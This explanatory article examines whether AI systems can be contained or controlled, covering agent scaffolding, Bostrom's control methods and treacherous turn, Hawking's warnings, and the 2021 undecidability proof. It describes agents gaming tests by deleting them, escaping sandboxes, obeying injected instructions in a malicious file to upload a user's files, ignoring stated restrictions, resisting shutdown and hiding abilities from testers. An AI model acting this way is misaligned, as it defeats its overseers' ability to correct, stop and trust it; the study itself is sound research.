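# Can deep learning systems be contained or controlled?

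## What does it mean to contain or control a deep learning system?

A deep learning system, such as ChatGPT or a program that sorts medical scans, is a trained neural network together with the software that runs it. Researchers in computer science and AI safety disagree about whether people can confine, direct and stop such systems, partly because they have different claims in mind. Some cite a 2021 proof that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than the best humans in practically every field. Others point to the record of current systems, including cases in 2026 when systems under test reached computers outside the test. It is hard to weigh a theorem about all conceivable programs against a log from one week of testing until "contain" and "control" are defined.

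### From weights to agents

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in a list of numbers, which may stand for the words of a sentence or the dots of a picture, passes them through a series of layers and puts out another list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. For the most basic kind of network, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write the step as

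h_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ)

where h_(ℓ−1) is the list that comes from the layer before, W_ℓ the table of weights, b_ℓ a list of stored offsets and σ the fixed function. A common choice of σ replaces every negative number with zero. Take a single unit with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and an offset of 1. Its sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so it passes on 0. Change the second weight to −0.5 and the sum becomes 0.5, which the unit passes on as it is. Large models hold billions or even trillions of such adjustable numbers.

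A training program, not a person, sets a network's weights. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous collection of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training refines it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or that a checker can confirm, and penalising others. Networks are hard to control partly because they are made this way. If an ordinary payroll program underpays someone, a programmer can look for the faulty line, but a network's behaviour comes from a vast number of multiplications at once, and changing it usually means more training.

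The word "model" refers to the trained network alone. In one run, a language model passes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), through all its layers once and produces a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again with the same weights, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred runs. Amo Alonso and Pavone give the example of a user who asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday. The model produces, token by token, a question about whether the user wants a morning or afternoon flight. The software then adds the user's answer to the text, and the model continues from there.

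An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model now receives the results of its own commands instead of the traveller's answers. When it produces a line that the software recognises as an instruction, such as to open a file or search a website, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished, or when a person or a time limit stops it. Since the weights do not change during the task, an agent on a long job keeps its memory outside the network, in notes that it saves to a file and reads back later.

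Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. They call this additional software scaffolding. The distinction matters for control because a model on its own only turns numbers into other numbers. Scaffolding lets a model's output delete a database, and people can build restrictions into the same software.

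### One agent on a sealed computer

Imagine that a company asks an agent to repair a payroll program. The agent works on a computer that is supposed to have no network connection. It has the program, a set of tests that the program fails, and a folder from which a programmer will copy the finished work. The company tells the agent to make all the tests pass.

Containment means keeping a system from affecting the outside world except through permitted channels. *How we contain Claude across products*, by engineers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, contrasts supervision of what an agent does with containment, which concerns what it is able to do. It describes training as shaping only what a model tends to do.

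Control is people's ability to make a system do what they choose, and to correct or stop it. Alignment is a property of the system itself, which is aligned if it aims at what its developers or users intend. Verification is showing that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) also counts weaker justifications as verification. It distinguishes verification from validation, the question of whether the specification was the right one.

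If the agent deletes the failing tests, all the remaining tests pass, but the payroll program is as broken as before. The agent is still contained, because nothing has left the computer, but it is misaligned. If the programmer notices, restores and locks the tests, and gets a proper repair, then people have kept control of a misaligned agent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, because safety measures may keep an unaligned system under control. If the agent keeps altering the tests after being ordered to leave them alone, the company can no longer direct it but can still shut it down.

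Read literally, of course, the agent did as it was told. Uuk and colleagues take from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy a scale of four kinds of control that makes sense of this:

- Under explicit control a system follows orders to the letter.
- Under implicit control it applies common sense to them.
- Under intention-based control it works out what the person probably wanted.
- Under delegated control it acts without orders, on its own estimate of what people would approve.

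The types of control further down the list produce absurdly literal results less often and leave more of the decision to the machine. Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, after which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

A well-aligned agent can break containment. Suppose a technician forgot to switch off the computer's wireless card, and the payroll program sends a report to its manufacturer every time it starts. When the agent runs the program to check its repair, as the company would want, salary data goes out. Real cases are less clear. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, to complete a task. Such a model did what the user wanted but went against the developer who set up the sandbox, so whether it was aligned depends on whose intentions count.

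A container that works can still let harm out through the channels it permits, so the protection it gives depends on which channels those are. If the programmer copies the repaired program from the folder, a flaw in it could pay the wages to a stranger. In one case that Anthropic describes, an agent followed hidden instructions in a malicious file and uploaded a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, using an address that the sandbox had to allow for the product to function. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that agents in British government tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without leaving their sandbox.

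Verification has a similar weak point, because a program can be proved to have a property and still fail at its job. Engineers might prove that the repaired program never pays anyone a negative amount, but a program that pays the staff nothing also has that property. Conversely, the company could run an unverified agent for years and be satisfied with its work.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment is not enough for control, because aligned behaviour does not guarantee that people can stop or override an agent while it is working. They define controllability as staying interruptible, overridable, redirectable and constrainable while running. They disagree with Uuk and colleagues less than it seems, because the two groups have different kinds of system in mind. Uuk and colleagues mean one that *robustly* pursues what its developers intend, which would include halting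 on request. Li and colleagues mean systems that are safe "in expectation", and a system can behave well on average while ignoring one stop order in fifty. But even a perfectly aligned agent can't obey an order that hasn't reached it. If the software delivers no messages until a six-hour copying job ends, an agent told to stop at the start of the job won't receive the order for six hours.

Casper and colleagues warn that definitions of control vary a good deal. Many safety researchers use "AI control" in a narrower sense, found in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), to mean monitoring and intervention that should work even if the system is actively trying to subvert them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as something people have when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve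 them. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. The company in the example could lose control of the agent for an afternoon and keep control of its payroll by paying the wages by hand, while its employees may have had no control at any point.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

The mathematical argument uses three more terms. A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer, and an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a program can carry out. A universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. The mathematician Alan Turing described one in the 1930s. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop is a universal machine, so it can run a game, a payroll program or a neural network without rewiring.

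A yes-or-no question that covers infinitely many cases is decidable if a single algorithm finishes with the right answer in every case. For example, whether one whole number divides another exactly is decidable, since long division settles it for any pair with a nonzero divisor. Turing proved that whether a given program will ever finish on a given input is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every program and input. Running the program can confirm that it finishes, but if it is still running after a year, it could still finish later or run forever.

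Undecidable questions still have many easy cases. A program that only prints "hello" will finish, and one that only goes back to its beginning will run forever. Turing proved only that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish.

It matters whether a check errs by passing unsafe items or by rejecting safe ones. A sound check never passes an unsafe item, though it may reject safe ones, and a complete check never rejects a safe item. Suppose that sixty genuine messages and forty spam messages arrive in a mailbox. A strict filter delivers thirty-five of the genuine messages and no spam. It is sound if it would never deliver spam, whatever arrived. A lenient filter delivers all sixty genuine messages and six spam messages. It is complete if it would never hold back a genuine message.

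Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A spam filter that blocks all mail is sound because it lets no spam through, and one that delivers all mail is complete because it blocks no legitimate mail. A filter with both properties would classify every message correctly. So where a safety question is undecidable, no algorithm that always finishes can be both sound and complete. A sound check is still possible, but it will reject some safe systems. How often it does so depends on the check and on the systems people submit to it.

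### Four meanings of "uncontrollable"

The word "uncontrollable" covers at least four claims, and one can be true while another is false. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish, but anyone can switch off a laptop that is running a program.

The most general claim is that *no method can guarantee safety for every possible system*. This is a mathematical claim, and the 2021 containment proof is an argument for it. Test results can neither support nor refute it, because even a million well-behaved models would be a tiny sample of all possible programs. The claim also implies nothing about any particular program.

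Someone may mean instead that *no guarantee exists for this system*, with these weights and this software. That claim needs a date, because a guarantee could be produced later. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe generative AI as lacking the behavioural guarantees that control theory, the engineering of systems that correct themselves through feedback, has brought to aircraft and power grids. This gap in present methods is weak evidence that a system will misbehave, because most software in daily use also comes without a proof.

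A third claim is that *people cannot reliably get the behaviour they ask for*. Researchers test this by setting a system many tasks and recording how often it complies. This rate can differ between models and between tasks. Li and colleagues gave agents deliberately risky tasks with explicit restrictions, and found that the agents often acknowledged a restriction but still pursued the forbidden goal. Such rates apply to ordinary use only as far as the tests resemble it. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of behaviour relevant to loss of control, on systems released up to mid-2025, and judged that none had high external validity, which is the degree to which findings hold outside the laboratory.

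Finally, the claim may be that *people cannot stop or confine the system*. The relevant evidence includes breakout attempts, shutdown drills and incident reports. A single escape shows that a barrier failed, but a thousand runs with no reported escape could mean either that nothing got through or that nobody noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, emphasizes the second possibility, arguing that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do and that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see.

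## What did Hawking and Bostrom warn of?

The physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 that people might fail to control advanced AI. Siri and self-driving cars were then among the field's landmarks, and neither man thought such products threatened humanity. Hawking described the danger in a few much-quoted sentences, while Bostrom argued for it at length, in steps that observers can compare with how real systems behave.

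The worry predates Hawking's and Bostrom's warnings. In a 1951 passage that Wilks (2019) quotes, Turing suggested that if a machine could think more intelligently than people, they might keep it "in a subservient position" by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can, including its own successors. Hawking and Bostrom both took up this idea of runaway self-improvement, now usually called an intelligence explosion.

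### Hawking's statements

In May 2014 Hawking wrote an article for The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence*, about a superhuman machine, was in cinemas, and they argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They wrote that no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain. Such machines could repeatedly improve their own design, outsmart financial markets and develop weapons that people cannot understand. In the short term the effect of AI would depend on who controls it, and in the long term "on whether it can be controlled at all". They left that question open, but warned that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", and complained that hardly anyone outside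 a few non-profit institutes was studying those risks.

The most famous warning came that December, when Hawking told the BBC that the development of full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, BBC, 2014). The interviewer had asked about his new speech software, which learned how he wrote and suggested his next word, much as a language model does on a far larger scale. Hawking said that such primitive AI had proved very useful, but he feared AI that could match or surpass humans. It would then redesign itself ever faster, while humans were limited by slow biological evolution.

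In January 2015 Hawking signed a much milder open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It predicts no catastrophe and asks for research to ensure that AI systems do "what we want them to do". Bostrom signed it, but so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent critic of such fears, so signing it is weak evidence of what someone thought of the danger. The accompanying research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), sums up the problem of control as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" It justifies long-term work by analogy with home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. The institute has since hardened its position, and its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with more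 than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable.

In October 2015 a graduate in AI asked Hawking whether his warning concerned current machine learning or the distant future. "The latter", he replied, in answers reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). He added that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive and that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of people who flood an anthill when they build a hydroelectric dam, even though they don't hate the ants.

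*Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of Hawking's posthumous book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), repeats much of this. Hawking writes that computers are likely to overtake human intelligence within a hundred years if their speed and memory keep doubling every eighteen months. He also writes that researchers "must work to create AI that can be controlled", which suggests he thought control was possible. At the end he asks whether people couldn't just pull the plug, and answers with a joke about a computer that declares itself God and fuses the plug. He doesn't explain in detail why a machine would do that.

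### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom concludes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a "plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Default" means what happens without a special effort to prevent it.

One premise is that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. Bostrom thinks this could follow from an intelligence explosion, in which a system goes from modest ability to superintelligence too fast for rivals to catch up. Betz (2017) reconstructs the argument step by step in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and lists this advantage as a premise separate from any claim about goals. A hostile system without it could still do harm, but people could fight back.

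The next premise is that being intelligent does not make a system good. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this the orthogonality thesis: in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "final goal" to mean something an agent pursues for its own sake, and "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use such skill to cure diseases or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom argues that even if a fully rational being would have to obey certain moral truths, a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational.

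The thesis is about what is possible, and it has exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. To argue that there is a danger, Bostrom adds that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, is technically easier to build than a concern for human welfare. That was a natural claim about programs whose goals someone writes down, but it is less obvious for a network that learns from an enormous amount of human writing and is never given a written final goal.

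Bostrom argues that even a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi could threaten people. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, some subgoals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, better technology and more resources. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a job if it keeps running, but a 30% chance of being switched off first. Its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Disabling the off switch raises that to 90%, whether the job is repairing a payroll program or proving a theorem.

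An agent has less reason to resist being stopped if its goal gives as much credit for stopping on request as for finishing. Bostrom allows for other exceptions. An agent may change its own goals to win the trust of a trading partner, and one that can copy itself may care little about whether any particular copy survives. For weak agents, or agents with strong competitors, acquiring resources may not be worthwhile. Where the thesis holds, a superintelligence would have reason to take resources that people need and to remove anyone who might interfere.

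### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that testing an AI in a sandbox and releasing it only if it behaves well is not a reliable precaution, because an unfriendly AI would also behave well if it were clever enough to know that it wouldn't otherwise get out. In what he calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, then turns on people without warning once it is strong enough to win. Before that, it might fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

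How much a tester can learn from clean test results depends on whether an unfriendly system can recognise the tests. Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly. If an unfriendly system has a 10% chance of revealing itself in each test, it has about a 12% chance of passing twenty independent tests. After twenty clean results, the tester should lower the probability that the system is unfriendly from 50% to about 11%. But if an unfriendly system would recognise and pass every test, the probability should stay at 50% however many tests the system passes.

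Bostrom imagines how a reasonable industry could misjudge the danger of AI. Over decades, driverless cars crash less as they get smarter, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. Engineers conclude from good data that smarter systems are safer, and people who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong. A project then tests a far more general system, sees excellent results and releases it.

The AI in this story need not deceive anyone. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might do so for years by giving good answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier helpfulness was sincere in a sense, because helping was then the best way to reach the same goal. In another variant the AI lets its developers shut it down, but malfunctions in a way that makes them trust its successor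 too much.

### Eight ways to control a superintelligence

Bostrom's control problem is how a project can ensure that the superintelligence it builds does not harm the project's interests. He compares it to the problem an owner faces after hiring a manager, since the owner cannot watch everything the manager does. Background checks and audits help with human employees, but he argues that developers must have a control method working before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be able to prevent them from adding one.

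Bostrom divides the possible methods into four kinds of capability control, which limits what the system can do, and four kinds of motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The first kind of capability control is boxing. Physical boxing removes robot arms and other ways to act on the world, and surrounds the computer with a metal mesh to block radio waves, which the system might produce by moving electrons around in its circuits. Informational boxing cuts the network connection and limits communication, in the strictest version to yes or no answers. The human who reads the answers remains a weak point, since a superintelligence might persuade or trick that person into letting it out.

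Incentive methods reward an AI for cooperating. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the AI's final goal is to receive secret number sequences, which its developers hand out one at a time and destroy if it tries to seize them. The first sequence is worth 99% of everything the AI could ever gain, the second 99% of what is left, and so on. Bostrom supposes that rebellion carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next sequence, and cooperation less than 1%. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum from the first sequence alone, while rebellion is worth at most 0.98 if a failed rebel gets nothing more. The margin is tiny, and it depends on the AI trusting its operators. If the AI saw a 3% chance that they would fail to deliver the sequences, it would value cooperation at no more than 0.97 and might do better by rebelling.

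Stunting an AI means running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting its information. An AI that is stunted too little may find a way to make itself smarter, while one that is stunted too much is "just another piece of dumb software". Restricting information is harder than it sounds. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might infer a good deal about human instruments, science and society from a library on peptide chemistry alone.

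Tripwires are automatic tests that shut the system down at signs of danger. One example is a fake network socket that switches the machine off if the AI tries to use it. Others watch for a sudden jump in ability, or scan the AI's internal processes for its first intention to deceive. Bostrom notes that such scanning may not work for some neural networks, because their internal representations need not match human concepts. He considers this a possible reason to avoid such designs, though the industry went on to adopt them. Tripwires also add no safety if impatient managers simply switch the system back on after an alarm.

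The four kinds of motivation selection are meant to make a system safe even if nothing confines it:

- **Direct specification** means writing down rules or a goal. Bostrom doubts that anyone could get this right the first time. A rule against harming humans, for example, would need a definition of harm and a way to weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to a few.
- **Domesticity** means giving the system modest goals, such as answering questions accurately while affecting the world as little as possible in other ways.
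- **Indirect normativity** means specifying a procedure by which the system can work out suitable values, instead of listing the values.
- **Augmentation** means starting from an agent whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent without corrupting them.

### Isolation and usefulness

According to Bostrom, boxing is easy to do, works with many designs and is unlikely to cause a disaster that would not have happened anyway. He says its main drawback is that it makes the system less useful. A completely isolated superintelligence would be "rather useless", because it would have no effect on the world. Scientists couldn't study it without ending the isolation, since a system that expects observers could influence them through its power consumption or the way it breaks down.

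The trade-off appears with ordinary tasks too. If the payroll agent could only answer yes or no, sending a repaired program of ten kilobytes would take 80,000 answers. A shared folder removes that limit for both useful and harmful content. A narrow channel is less limiting when the useful answer is short, as when a bank asks whether a payment looks fraudulent. People can also check a channel's contents, but checking takes time and requires a person or program able to recognise the harm. John Danaher, summarising Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), points out that some sponsors and developers may not tolerate the loss of function.

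Bostrom therefore treats confinement as a temporary aid. He advises developers to regard physical boxing as "icing on the cake", and stunting and tripwires as extra protection mainly during development. In 2015 he said that limiting a system's abilities could help early on, but that nobody could expect to keep a "super-intelligent genie" in its bottle for long, according to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015). These are reasons to expect confinement to fail against a very capable system, but they don't prove that it will. Other researchers attempted a proof in 2021.

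*Superintelligence 13*, a guide for a 2014 reading group on the book, adds competition as a reason, since a less careful project may release its AI while another keeps its own boxed. But the guide also suggests this may be too pessimistic, because a confined AI might do enough useful work to help people reach a safer position. Similarly, a barrier that would fail against a superintelligence can still hold against the weaker systems that come before it, and those systems might help build something better.

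### Early critics

The science writer Brian Clegg, whom the same guide quotes, liked the book but thought Bostrom had neglected the option of cutting an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Clegg is surely right about a program that runs in one building and has already alarmed its owners, and Bostrom himself says that weak agents are easy to control. But in the treacherous turn, the owners see no reason to switch the system off until it is too late.

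Kevin Kelly, another writer quoted there, expected people to reprogram any AI that made decisions they disliked. He found it hard to see why engineers would build a system that nobody could alter, or what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. Bostrom's 2012 paper answers the second point by arguing that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them. Experiments can test whether trained systems behave this way.

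In 2015, a biologist argued to Hawking that living things compete for resources because natural selection made them that way, and that machines have no such history. LeCun has similarly argued that AI never had to evolve a survival instinct. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could have any goals but replied, following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that survival and resources would help it achieve whatever goals it had. That is a good reply if the machine pursues goals over long periods, but a much weaker one for a model that answers one question and stops. The dispute therefore depends partly on how far developers go in building agents that plan ahead.

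The economist Robin Hanson thought that the values of AIs mattered less than whether they lived under shared institutions. In his view, people trust their neighbours because laws keep the peace, not because everyone has the same values. Bostrom accepts that social pressure can restrain an agent as long as others can punish it. No court could restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage, so the disagreement here is about whether a single system would get that far ahead.

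Other critics doubted the warnings as a whole. Wilks argues that science fiction helped motivate Bostrom's revival of the idea in his book. That may explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't identify a flaw in the argument. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC in 2014 that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he expected full AI within a few decades and said nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them.

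Bostrom was tentative. In his preface, he writes that many of the book's points are probably wrong and that the argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, likewise describes the book's subject as the future of AI. Bostrom also has not concluded that nobody should build superintelligence. In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting, and he often favours rapid development followed by a short pause before full deployment.

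### What would count as evidence?

Both warnings are about systems more capable than present ones, so the fact that present systems haven't taken over is only weak evidence against them. But if Bostrom's argument is right, signs of most of its steps should appear in systems well short of superintelligence.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not bring good goals | Developers can train equally capable models towards very different aims, including harmful ones | Models become better behaved as they become more capable, even without training for it, and harmful training makes them less capable |
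| Most goals lead to the same subgoals | Agents on unrelated tasks resist shutdown or collect access that nobody asked them to collect | Agents stop when told to, even when stopping ruins the task, and without special training to do so |
| Good behaviour under test can be a strategy | Models behave worse when they take themselves to be unobserved, or hide abilities from testers | Behaviour stays the same whether or not a model detects a test, and inspection of its internal workings finds no concealed aim |
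| Confinement fails against capable systems | More capable agents get through barriers that held weaker ones | Barriers hold against determined attempts by the most capable agents while useful work still gets out |
| One system could gain a decisive advantage | AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes a large one | Rival systems stay close together, and people can still undo what any one of them does |

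An agent that resists shutdown may be pursuing a subgoal, but it may also have misunderstood an instruction or be imitating a story from its training text. Researchers can tell these apart by rewording the shutdown order, changing the task and checking whether the resistance continues. For the first step, one capable model with a harmful aim is enough to show that capability and a harmful aim can occur together, but finding out how often this happens by accident takes many ordinary training runs.

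Good behaviour alone is weak evidence against the treacherous turn, because a safe system and a hostile one waiting for its chance would both behave well. Danaher remarks that if Bostrom is right, people should be "plagued by doubts" about what an advanced AI might do. But a system is unlikely to go from no deception to perfect deception in one step, so some models in between should try to deceive their testers and do it badly. Bostrom's tripwires are meant to catch such attempts. If researchers searched hard through several generations of increasingly capable models and found none, that would count against his warning, though less so if the models had also become better at recognising tests.

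## What does the proof that superintelligence cannot be contained show?

Bostrom gave reasons to expect confinement to fail against a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and four colleagues made the stronger claim that total containment is impossible in principle, because of limits on what any computer can work out. Their co-authors were Antonio Fernández Anta, Lorenzo Coviello, Andrés Abeliuk and Iyad Rahwan, and the paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021.

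The same six people had released a first version five years earlier, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), with the same theorem and proof. The later version is more careful. It replaces "such containment" with "total" containment and adds a concession about approximate solutions. The later version also sets the problem up differently. It assumes that a perfect box already holds the superintelligence, so experts can test it at leisure before deciding whether to let it out. The question is whether they could be certain of deciding correctly. The theorem is therefore about the decision to release a system, not about whether the system could escape from a locked box.

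### The halting problem

The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem. A modern version of Turing's argument, which dates from 1936, has four steps:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program and any input, it always answers "finishes" or "runs forever" after a finite time, and it is always right.
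2. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as an input, even to itself. A word-counting program can count its own words.
3. Use the checker to build a second program, Flip. Flip takes the text of a program and calls the checker to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. If the answer is "finishes", Flip goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Flip stops at once.
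4. Now give Flip its own text. If the checker answers that Flip finishes, Flip loops forever. If it answers that Flip runs forever, Flip stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker exists.

A faster computer or a cleverer programmer wouldn't help, because the argument applies to any checker that always answers and is always right.

Any Flip that somebody builds behaves in a definite way, even though Flip looks like a paradox. If a checker answers "runs forever" about every program, the Flip built from it stops at once, as anyone who reads the code can see. For each checker, Turing's argument gives a program that the checker gets wrong, but a different checker may get the same program right.

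### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. The first, Harm(R, D), takes a program R and its input D, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world. It returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE if it won't. Deciding this for every program and input is the harming problem. The second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm, then disables the program on TRUE and lets it run on FALSE. Control is easy to write given Harm, so the proof only has to show that Harm cannot be written. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that harm has an exact definition. This makes containment easier than it may be in practice, since Bostrom doubted that anyone could get such a rule right the first time.

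The proof uses an invented program, HaltHarm(T, I), which has two instructions:

1. execute T(I)
2. execute HarmHumans()

T is an arbitrary program that cannot affect the outside world by itself, and I is its input. HarmHumans() is a procedure that harms people and finishes in a finite time. The computer reaches the second instruction only if the first one ends, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T finishes on I.

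If Harm existed, then for any T and I, Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would return TRUE when T finishes on I and FALSE when it doesn't. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so Harm does not exist. This proves the paper's Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable.

For example, suppose T keeps adding 2 to a number until it reaches exactly 10. Starting from 4, T goes through 6 and 8 to 10 and stops, and HaltHarm then does its damage. Starting from 5, T goes through 7, 9 and 11 and continues forever, so HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and harms nobody. A person can see that T will never stop from 5 without running it, because 5 is odd, adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number, and 10 is even.

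But Harm would have to be right about every T. One possible T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) still lists it among the famous open problems. Harm would settle the conjecture by returning TRUE or FALSE.

The proof doesn't depend on what harm is. If the second instruction printed "hello", the same reasoning would show that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will print "hello".

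The paper also makes a claim that is less well supported than its theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues write that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R on D in isolation, since the check itself must do no harm, and in the abstract they give the need for such simulations as the reason strict containment is impossible. Theorem 1 does not depend on this claim, and the toy example counts against it. The remark about odd numbers proves, without any simulation, that HaltHarm is harmless when T starts from 5.

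### Rice's theorem

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published in February 2021 by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of the original paper's argument to a more general theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property.

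The proof resembles the one for harm. Suppose the property is doubling every number. For any program T and input I, we can write a program that receives a number x, runs T on I, discards the result and outputs 2x. This program doubles every number if T finishes on I, and otherwise never outputs anything. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program doubles every number would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties, with a small change if programs that never output anything have the property.

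Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, not properties of its text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which counting settles. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this restriction. They write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and they call a property non-trivial if some programs have it and some don't. Having at most 100 states fits their definition but is decidable. The slip matters in practice because "this program contains no instruction that opens a network connection" is also a property of the text, and a checker can enforce it.

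Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, since displaying superintelligence is another non-trivial property. This follows only for an algorithm that has to recognise every superintelligent program from its code. People discovered without such an algorithm that computers had become better at chess than the world champion. An exam with a fixed list of questions and a time limit for each one always ends. The theorem also doesn't cover speed, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same answers. An exam can still mislead, because it covers only the questions on it and because, as Bostrom feared, a system might fail on purpose.

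### From all programs to one machine

Theorem 1 concerns all programs, and Assumption 2 connects it to superintelligence. Under this assumption, a superintelligence's program R must be able to simulate a universal machine, its input D can include anything that a universal machine could run, and its programming language has at least one instruction that harms humans. Alfonseca and colleagues consider this in line with Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. They also cite Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine. They conclude in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

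The theorem shows that every checker gets some case wrong, which is much weaker than showing that "this machine cannot be contained". For any given case, some checker gets the answer right. The correct answer for one program with one input is either TRUE or FALSE, so if one checker always prints TRUE and another always prints FALSE, one of them is correct for that case. The difficulty is finding out which one. That requires an argument about the program in question, not an algorithm that works for all programs.

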